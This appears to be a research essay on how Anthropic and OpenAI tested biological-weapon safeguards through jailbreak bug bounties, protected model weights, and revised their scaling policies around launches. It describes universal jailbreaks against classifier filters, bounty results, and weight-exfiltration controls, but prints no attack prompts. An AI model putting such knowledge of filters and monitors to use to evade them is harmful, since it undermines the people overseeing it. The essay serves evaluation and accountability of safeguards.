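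The filters held for five days, but in the last two days four entrants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because the entrant had to change it substantially for some questions and supply parts of one answer in advance. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two who had won neither of the original prizes.

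The four winners took an estimated average of 50 hours each, and none took less than 33. After the first seven questions were answered, the last took at least three more hours. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told entrants almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a weapons maker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

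The next round tested the filters that Anthropic was preparing for ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), invited testers attacked these filters on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was already public, for rewards of up to $25,000. The round ended on 18 May, four days before the launch of Opus 4.

On launch day, Perrigo reported that the bounty programme had produced one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had patched, and that the researcher had received $25,000. That was the maximum reward in the May round, so the jailbreak probably came from that round. In its launch reports, Anthropic mentioned a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, found through the bounty and other testing, and said it had effective remedies for all of them.

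On 22 May, Anthropic moved the testers to a continuing programme on Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people had found on social media or public forums. Rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. This partly addressed Willison's complaint, since testers no longer needed a perfect method to earn a reward. Even when nobody won a reward, the programme let Anthropic check whether its offline monitors detected testers who got past the filters.

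Anthropic ran another bounty before it released Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that testers spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Fable 5's filters also covered cybersecurity and other subjects, so testers may have spent only some of those hours on biology.

After Fable 5 returned from a period under US export controls, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, this time for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the episode had shown that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed a five-level scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to obtain and to turn into an attack. A similar scale for biology would be much more informative than a count of universal jailbreaks.

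### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI opened applications for its ChatGPT agent bounty on launch day, 17 July 2025, and testing began on 29 July. Applications for its GPT-5 bounty opened 18 days after that model's launch. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes for the same number of questions, but also required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding app, so a jailbreak that worked in ChatGPT but not there would not have qualified. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI offers $25,000 bounty for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 bio safeguards* (2026) gives the testing period as 28 April to 27 July. OpenAI had published the model's system card on 23 April, the day applications opened.

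On 9 July 2026, the date of the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme for its frontier models, starting with GPT-5.6. It also doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

| Product | System card | Bounty testing began | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 29 July 2025, 12 days later | 10 | $25,000 |
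| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 16 September 2025, 40 days later | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 28 April 2026, 5 days later | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Programme announced the same day | Not announced | $50,000 |

OpenAI did not report any results when it announced the new programme. The larger prize suggests that nobody had yet won the top award for GPT-5.5, since OpenAI would have had less reason to double a prize that someone had already claimed. But it may also have wanted more testers, or been willing to pay for a second jailbreak. OpenAI plans to tell its researchers when it changes which models the programme covers, so outsiders may not know whether a later model is included.

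### Could a bounty stop a launch?

A bounty is a condition of launch only if testing ends early enough for the company to act on the results and the company treats some result as a reason not to launch. Testing in Anthropic's May 2025 round ended early enough, but the company's policy was much vaguer about whether any result would be a reason not to launch.

The baseline ASL-2 standard already called for a bounty for universal jailbreaks, so Anthropic would have needed one even without the ASL-3 designation. The ASL-3 standard required successful red-teaming but set no pass mark, and it mentioned jailbreak bounties only as one possible way to monitor the safeguards. But Anthropic counted its bounty towards four of the seven ASL-3 criteria. Anthropic therefore needed some convincing test of the filters before it could launch, and the bounty was one of the tests it chose.

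A winning entry did not stop the launch, and Anthropic's argument for releasing Opus 4 did not require it to. The company expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It was relying on such jailbreaks being rare and short-lived, so its plan allowed for a single one that it could patch. In its tests, training a new classifier against reported attacks took less than an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

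Anthropic had also announced the round's closing date in advance and the 22 May conference in early April, so it probably scheduled the bounty around the launch. A more serious result, such as a basic flaw that would take weeks to fix, could still have delayed Opus 4 or forced Anthropic to release it with tighter restrictions.

Anthropic also tested its filters on attacks from the first bounty that had drawn reasonably detailed answers from Claude. The older system blocked 93.1% of them, and the version it was preparing to release blocked 98.3%. That is a large improvement against known attacks, but people who design new ones will try to avoid whatever the filters recognise.

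The Fable 5 bounty comes closest to having been a condition of launch. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic described the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release", and the bounty had just ended without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic might have launched the model even if someone had found one, as it did with Opus 4.

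Testing under OpenAI's bounties began too late to stop the launch of the models they covered. Still, the ChatGPT agent bounty was part of the case for launching. In the agent's system card, OpenAI relied on its repair team and the bounty to learn of public jailbreaks after release and respond to them. But the bounty's testers started work after launch day, by which time OpenAI had already given the agent to its Pro, Plus and Team subscribers.

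In the meantime, OpenAI could look for jailbreaks on social media and in its own traffic, and contracted and government testers had attacked the agent before launch. The delay was harder to justify for GPT-5, which OpenAI launched with a known jailbreak unpatched. OpenAI already had rules, a prize and a list of vetted researchers from the agent's bounty, yet testing took 40 days to begin. By 2026, it had almost eliminated the delay.

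Starting the testing after launch has the advantage that testers attack the finished product. In May 2025, Anthropic's testers attacked the new filters on an older model, and Opus 4 might have behaved differently under the same attacks. It is probably best to hold one round before launch and continue afterwards, as Anthropic did. The first round need not take long, since 25 people working 40 hours each could do 1,000 hours of testing in a week.

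### What a bounty with no winner shows

Anthropic's February challenge gives a rough idea of how much an unclaimed bounty shows about the strength of a model's filters. Entrants found one clearly universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If discoveries came at random at that rate, testers of the same filters would find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours about 76% of the time, and none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The 1,000 hours on Fable 5 are therefore consistent with anything from no improvement since February 2025 to much stronger filters.

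Total hours also don't show how the work was divided. One thousand hours could mean 20 experts working 50 hours each, or 1,000 people trying for an hour each. February's winners each took at least 33 hours, so the second group would probably have found nothing even if the filters had a serious weakness.

The prize affects how long people keep trying. Anthropic calculated that its top reward of $26,000 came to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. But most testers do not succeed, and in February the payments averaged about $15 per hour of all participants' time. OpenAI's 2025 rules were even less attractive because only the first winner was promised the main prize. If 20 equally skilled people each worked 50 hours and one won $25,000, the average would be $25 an hour, and the other 19 might get nothing.

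Ticong (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, that OpenAI's ordinary security bounty offers nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, more than three times the $50,000 reward for a universal biological jailbreak. A serious security flaw may be harder to find, so the comparison doesn't prove that $50,000 is too little. But someone able to find both could reasonably spend their time on security instead.

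Anthropic recognised that its bounty might stop working if a jailbreak was worth more elsewhere. It planned to watch black markets, track how many testers were active, and raise the rewards if necessary. Even a generous reward would not attract someone who wanted to use the jailbreak to make a weapon. The bounty helps against that person only if a tester finds and reports the same weakness first.

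Secrecy makes the results of OpenAI's bounties especially hard to interpret. The nondisclosure agreements for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner could not freely announce the result. The lack of a public winner may mean that nobody succeeded, that few people tried, or that OpenAI paid someone and fixed the problem. OpenAI has good reasons to keep the methods secret, but it could publish the number of active testers, their hours and the number of successful entries without helping an attacker.

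A successful entry may also be less dangerous than an unrestricted model. In February, the jailbroken answers that passed were less detailed on average than an unrestricted model's on seven of the eight questions, partly because entrants moved on once they passed. Anthropic later tested how useful one expert's jailbreak would be to novices. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them.

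The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, while the group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally weak. Still, the result shows why a company should measure what a winning jailbreak lets people do before deciding whether to delay a launch.

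## Protecting the model weights, and the rule change before Opus 4

Anyone who stole the weights could run the model outside the company's control, without any of its filters, and train away its refusals. The same is possible with an open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

Protecting the weights from theft can affect a model's schedule. A filter isn't needed until customers can use the model, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. Anthropic therefore applied its ASL-3 Security Standard even to models it was only storing. Until it met the standard, it had to protect the weights in an equivalent way, such as keeping them on an isolated network, or delete them as a last resort. It also promised to pause training any comparably capable model until it met the standard.

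### Anthropic's new controls

The baseline ASL-2 standard is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights, including those by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and governments that use the same methods on many targets. It doesn't cover governments that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources.

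In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described four main controls out of more than 100 new ones. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much storage that a low limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but if the weights fill one terabyte, copying them would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and three months at one megabit a second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to make them low enough only over time, so they probably gave much less protection at launch than it eventually wanted.

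Another control requires employees who want access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one account would still need the other person's approval. Anthropic also allows only approved software on company devices, which blocks simpler malware, and requires stricter review of changes to sensitive code. Claude helps review routine changes so that engineers don't lose much time.

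Anthropic had planned much of this well before Opus 4. In October 2024, it published a list of intended ASL-3 controls that included approval by several people, approved software and mandatory code review, and said many of them were already in place. The list didn't mention limits on outbound data, so those limits were probably among the newest controls at launch.

Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related jobs. At launch, the figure was 5.2%, just inside that range. In a company of 1,000 people, three departures from the security staff would have taken it below 5%.

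The standard required Anthropic to plan audits but not to complete them before launch. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. At launch, Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Its report doesn't include the auditors' findings or an independent test of the finished system.

### OpenAI's shorter statement

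In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI covered security in one paragraph and a closing sentence. It listed general measures, including limits on outbound data, but gave no staffing figure and did not specify which attackers it expected to stop. Elsewhere in the card, it mentioned additional controls against theft of the helpful-only version, which would be especially useful to an attacker because it has no refusals to remove. OpenAI repeated the sentence about these controls in its *GPT-5* system card.

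OpenAI did not say whether its measures met its High security standard. It said only that its safeguards were "consistent with High capability models", which may or may not cover security. AI Lab Watch's review of the launch, *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025), called the security passage "vacuous". It judged that OpenAI probably believed it had met the standard, but that outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

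Part of the problem is that the standard consists mostly of general principles, such as giving each employee only the access they need. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a company's level of security is impossible to judge from such principles, and calls for more accountability. A plain statement would still have been useful, because employees who knew it was false could have challenged it. Vague requirements are also easier to meet on time. Anthropic named the attackers it had to stop, which gave its critics a much more specific standard to judge it by.

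### The change of 14 May

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. Version 2.2 of its policy excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as people who have or can request access to systems that process model weights, regardless of skill.

| Insider | Before 14 May | From 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
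| Has access to those systems or can request it | Covered | Excluded |
| Works secretly for a government | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He thought the exception might cover a large share of the technical staff, because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. He also doubted that Anthropic could resist organised cybercrime unless it was secure against its own staff, since criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

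He also suspected that Anthropic had briefly broken its policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, the old wording still applied. Greenblatt saw little reason for Anthropic to change the wording if its existing controls already satisfied it. He acknowledged other explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep.

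Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. In the policy's changelog, it argued that the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to allow this. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model.

This argument is only partly convincing. One thief who posts the weights online also gives many people an unguarded model, and Anthropic can't patch the copies. But a dishonest employee might be more likely to sell the weights to a competitor or a government, and the threshold concerns amateurs. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument for biological weapons, and he did not consider temporarily weaker security for Opus 4 a serious danger. He worried more about later models that could greatly speed up AI research, because the same standard would have to protect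 them too.

Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by publishing a few facts. The number of employees who have access, or can request it, would show whether the change was minor. The date on which Anthropic decided Opus 4 needed ASL-3, with an assessment of its controls on that date against the old wording, would show whether it had followed its policy. A test of whether one authorised employee acting alone could copy the weights would be even more useful. The two-person rule should make that difficult, even though the standard no longer requires protection against such an employee.

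The timing gives some support to both sides. Anthropic's board must approve policy changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so work on this change began before 14 May, when the company was already preparing to launch. But Anthropic had decided months earlier to give its next model stronger protections regardless of its test results, so it had less need for an early formal decision about Opus 4 and may not have made one until after the change.

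The best evidence of the motive for the rule change is Karnofsky's later remark that protecting the weights against skilled employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available. This remark makes it likely that Anthropic changed the requirement to match what it could finish, as Greenblatt charged, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ever violated the earlier requirement.

### The promise to define ASL-4 first

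Anthropic had already dropped another requirement that spring. In September 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that since an October 2024 revision the levels had referred only to sets of safeguards, not to models as well. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was nearing the next level.

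Anthropic was right about the threshold, because version 2.2 defines CBRN-4, the next level of weapons capability, as the ability to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the standard of a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic could compare Opus 4 with that definition, and it concluded that the model did not need ASL-4. But it left the details of the ASL-4 protections to a future update, so Lovely was right that something was missing. Anthropic would have had no published standard to meet if Opus 4 had done much better on the tests.

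Anthropic had disclosed the change, but not prominently. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it wrote that it would no longer promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on Anthropic's policy updates page mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

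One reader of Lovely's article asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. That would be a weak defence, because the policy requires Anthropic to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold. A better defence is that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise 52 days before the launch, but people who had relied on it since 2023 had little reason to check a changelog for its removal.

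### Whether Anthropic met the narrower standard

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even the revised policy. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, but Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka thought that if an executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to steal the weights, the team could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights without much difficulty.

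He did not consider this especially reckless. He put the chance at about 6% that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting in the next year. He objected that Anthropic had promised something it probably could not deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He later told Habryka that the 14 May change dealt with the concern. Karnofsky agreed that the policy excluded this kind of theft. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies who had authorised access, and cited a similar definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency.

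The wording favours Habryka, because the footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees" and a separate requirement covers partners' systems. Habryka had expected the exception to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that Karnofsky's reading would extend it to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought most of the people covered worked at Anthropic. He wrote that he had understood the exception to mean people authorised to use the weights, and that even after asking colleagues he wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems that process the weights.

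That uncertainty matters more than the unlikely theft. Six months after Anthropic called the change minor, two of its senior staff were relying on it to exclude a threat that few readers of the policy would have expected it to exclude. Greenblatt had asked at the start what the phrase meant, and one of the people best placed to know could not fully explain it.

People also disagree about how easily a partner could steal the weights. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers to keep even its own staff from reading customers' data, and that the security company NCC Group had found no gaps in the design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access had often defeated protected hardware. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but Clinton said he could not discuss specific partners.

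In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Such a review could examine the dates and internal records relevant to Greenblatt's suspicion, though it would not judge how good the security was. Anthropic's policy updates page, last updated in May 2026, lists no third-party review of its ASL-3 security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its newer risk reports, which may make future disputes easier to resolve.

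### Changing the requirement instead of the date

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development or delay new models whenever its safety measures fell behind. But a company that writes its own requirements can also change them when it falls short. Anthropic had done this on a smaller scale in 2024, when it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, disclosed the delay, and extended the interval to six months. It gave a sensible reason, that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, but it still adjusted the rule to match what it could do.

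The May 2025 change may therefore have prevented a delay. If Anthropic's controls did not meet the old wording, its policy would still have allowed it to keep the weights on an isolated network for a while, but it would have struggled to serve customers through several cloud companies that way. Its other options would have been to launch later, find an equally protective measure, or break its policy. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it faced that choice or how long the missing work would have taken. But the possibility makes the on-time launch of Opus 4 weaker evidence that the original requirements were easy to meet.

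Changing the requirement may still have been the right decision if protecting the weights from authorised employees would have taken many months and added little safety. But the people who proposed the change also decided whether the safeguards were sufficient and whether to launch. Anthropic could avoid much of the suspicion by applying a looser rule only to models it has not yet started to evaluate. If it can't wait that long, it could launch under the old rule with a public exception that states which requirement it has missed and when it expects to meet it.

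## The pace of releases after the safeguards became standard

Anthropic and OpenAI released major models more often after their first biological designations than before. The median gap between releases fell from three and a half months to two at Anthropic, and from three months to two at OpenAI. These figures depend heavily on which releases count as major, and a shorter gap doesn't rule out a delay to each launch.

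### The releases from 2024 to 2026

The tables list general-purpose models that each company offered widely under a new name or version number. They leave out the smallest models, specialised models such as GPT-Rosalind, open-weight models, and models offered only to selected partners. They also include two exceptions: an October 2024 upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept its name but was a substantially better model, and ChatGPT agent, which was a product built around a model but received OpenAI's first High designation. Anthropic dates its releases by month in its Transparency Hub, so the gaps below are in calendar months, and releases in the same month count as one.

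| Month | Anthropic release | Biological designation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 family | None |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | None |
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | ASL-3 for Opus 4 only |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 |
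| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | CB-1 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | CB-1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 5 | CB-1 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | CB-1 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Below CB-2, the next threshold up |

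| Month | OpenAI release | Biological designation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | None |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | None |
| December 2024 | o1 | None |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | None |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | None |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High for the reasoning model |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | High |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | High |
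| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No change from High announced |

The OpenAI list ends with GPT-6 Astra. Counting the updates that followed that autumn, starting with GPT-6.1, would not raise OpenAI's later median.

In the next table, the gap that ends with a company's first designated release counts as "before". The last two rows include only the first release of each new generation.

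| Releases counted | Median gap before | Median gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all listed | 3.5 months (4 gaps) | 2 months (10 gaps) |
| OpenAI, all listed | 3 months (5 gaps) | 2 months (7 gaps) |
| Anthropic, new generations | 14 months (1 gap) | 13 months (1 gap) |
| OpenAI, new generations | 4 months (3 gaps) | 13 months (1 gap) |

Anthropic clearly released models faster after Opus 4 if minor versions count. The gaps between its releases were all at least three months before Opus 4 and at most three months afterward. At OpenAI, three-month gaps were common in both periods, so the difference could easily be chance. If ChatGPT agent is left out and the later period starts with GPT-5, OpenAI's gap falls less, from 3 months to 2.5.

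Excluding minor versions, Anthropic's pace barely changed. Claude 4 came 14 months after Claude 3, and Fable 5, the first model of the fifth generation, came 13 months after Claude 4. OpenAI appears to have slowed a great deal, but only because this calculation treats o1 and o3 as new generations, which is reasonable because they were its first reasoning models. Counting only whole GPT numbers gives 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and 13 between GPT-5 and GPT-6, which would mean OpenAI more than doubled its pace. These generation figures are weak evidence because there are only one or two gaps to compare before and after the safeguards became standard.

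### Why the gaps cannot isolate the designations

If biological safeguards delay every launch by the same amount, they lengthen only the gap that ends with the first designated launch. For example, if a company planned to launch a model on the first day of every second month and safeguards added three weeks to each launch, it would launch on the 22nd instead, and its later launches would still be two months apart. The gap before the first designated launch was three months at both companies, which tied for the shortest of Anthropic's early gaps and equaled OpenAI's median.

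Safeguards would lengthen the gaps between later releases only if they added time to each launch or continued to keep staff from working on the next model. The companies' faster pace is some evidence against that, but several other things changed at the same time, and most of them would have shortened the gaps.

Both companies had more computing power. Anthropic developed Opus 5 on cloud capacity from Microsoft as well as Amazon and Google, the two suppliers it had listed for earlier models. It still did not have enough computing power for everything it wanted to do. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed.

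The improvements between versions also became smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that, overall, the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The card is dated 28 May, 12 days before the launch of Fable 5. A company that releases every small improvement will have short gaps between releases whatever its safety policy requires. Reusing filters from earlier launches made frequent releases easier, and Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same biological protections as Opus 4.8. The companies also used their own models for more of their research and engineering, though Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

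The effect of competition on release pace is hard to separate from that of the safeguards, but other companies' releases give a rough idea of it. xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok 4 that July and Grok 4.1 in November, so the gaps between releases shrank from six months to five and then four. xAI announced no designation comparable to ASL-3 or High, but it did add filters for biological and chemical weapons to Grok 4, so it isn't an example of a company with no safeguards.

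Google's case is closer to those of its two American rivals. In August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its main model that spends longer on hard problems, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Google reported in the model card that Deep Think had reached the early warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google sets this threshold below the level it considers critical, to give itself time to prepare. It did not conclude that Deep Think had reached the critical level.

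Google released its main models in February 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), December 2024 (Gemini 2.0), March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro), at intervals of ten, three and eight months. The biological warning came during the eight-month interval, which was still shorter than the ten-month interval, when there was no warning. Three companies that reached similar conclusions about biology within three months of one another therefore had different release patterns, and a fourth sped up without announcing a designation. This comparison does not show a large effect of biological designations on the pace of releases.

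### How the exception became routine

Anthropic came to use much less extensive tests to decide whether a model needed the heightened protections. For Opus 4, it had run a trial with human participants and had experts question the model for three days. Its policy called for a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than its predecessors. Four months after Opus 4, it judged that Sonnet 4.5 did not meet that condition, but applied ASL-3 anyway. For Sonnet 4.6, in February 2026, it used a shorter process that compared the model's automated test scores with those of Opus 4.6, which already had the protections. In October, it used automated tests alone to place Haiku 5.5 at CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

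Anthropic's reasoning also changed. By July 2026, fourteen months after the first designation, it still had not settled whether any of its models could help an amateur make a known weapon, but it no longer needed an answer before a launch. When it released Opus 5 that month, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes our threshold". It treated Opus 5 as past the threshold because the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones it had "conservatively treated" that way.

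Designating each stronger model by comparison with an earlier one saves time, and it is sensible if the filters are cheap to run and block few harmless questions. It also makes a mistaken designation very hard to correct. Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to the baseline, but it has since retired the model and still lists it under ASL-3. Because every stronger model inherited that designation, Anthropic would now have to reverse a long series of decisions if evidence showed that the first one had been unnecessary.

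Anthropic directed more of its difficult testing at the next level, ASL-4. In November 2025 it fully assessed whether Opus 4.5 needed ASL-4 safeguards. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 led to much higher scores and fewer critical errors than earlier models, but the remaining errors still made the protocols unworkable. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but warned that a clear answer might soon be "difficult or impossible" to get with its existing methods. If Anthropic had kept the 2025 policy, the next designation could have been far more disruptive than the first, because it had not yet defined or built the ASL-4 safeguards.

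### The policy of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the earlier version's implied commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful companies continued would make it fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, without making the world safer.

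The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic firmly committed to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It moved stronger measures, including protecting model weights against theft by the most capable governments, to its recommendations for the industry. It no longer specifies safeguards for levels further ahead.

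Version 3.0 also splits the weapons threshold into CB-1, for "non-novel" weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer have a threshold.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed the change for GovAI. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought that without its old commitment to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious. They did not expect a report admitting unacceptable risk to have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway.

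Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new transparency measures. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They thought it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval for models above a certain capability. They argued that if the problem really is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

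Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more positively as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protections. Retaining the promise to pause and then using this exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little risk. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. They also valued its public list of safety goals and its new Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections.

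Anthropic had firmly committed to safeguards it had already been running for nine months, so another designation at the 2025 level would require little new work. Under the old policy, a designation at the next level would have required safeguards that were not yet finished. Under the new one, Anthropic can decide how much more to do and whether to delay a launch. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not promise to do so.

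On 26 May, 14 days before launching Fable 5, Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, in version 3.3 to "better track the threat model of concern". In April, it had described CB-2 as covering models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support. By September, its main reason for placing models below CB-2 was that they could not substitute for scarce human experts, which seems a harder test to meet than significant help. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, so the model might have crossed the April version of the threshold.

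The timing resembles that of the change to the security standard eight days before Opus 4's release, though crossing CB-2 would probably have mattered less. Anthropic had firmly committed to the same standard, ASL-3, at both biological thresholds, and it gave Fable 5 much broader biological filters than ASL-3 required.

### Designations in autumn 2026

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2. Experts who tested it found the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1, the less restricted twin of Fable 5.1, below CB-2. Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that non-expert users did not notice.

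In 2025, customers could tell roughly what they could ask an Anthropic model from whether it had ASL-3. A model's designation no longer shows this, because Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader filters than Sonnet 5.5, which had the same designation.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biological threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the publicly available version, shows that most Claude apps pass flagged biology questions to Opus 5 rather than the newer and better Opus 5.5, probably because Opus 5.5 also has the broad biological filters. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1, so the cost of running the safeguards did not stop Anthropic from cutting the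 price.

Cybersecurity replaced biology as OpenAI's most serious designation. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and in September GPT-6 Astra became its first model at Critical, the level above High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists seven main points about the launch, none about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes biological requests in a test of resistance to jailbreaks, along with requests about violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had designated the less capable GPT-5.6 as High in biology and announced no change for Astra, so Astra presumably kept that designation.

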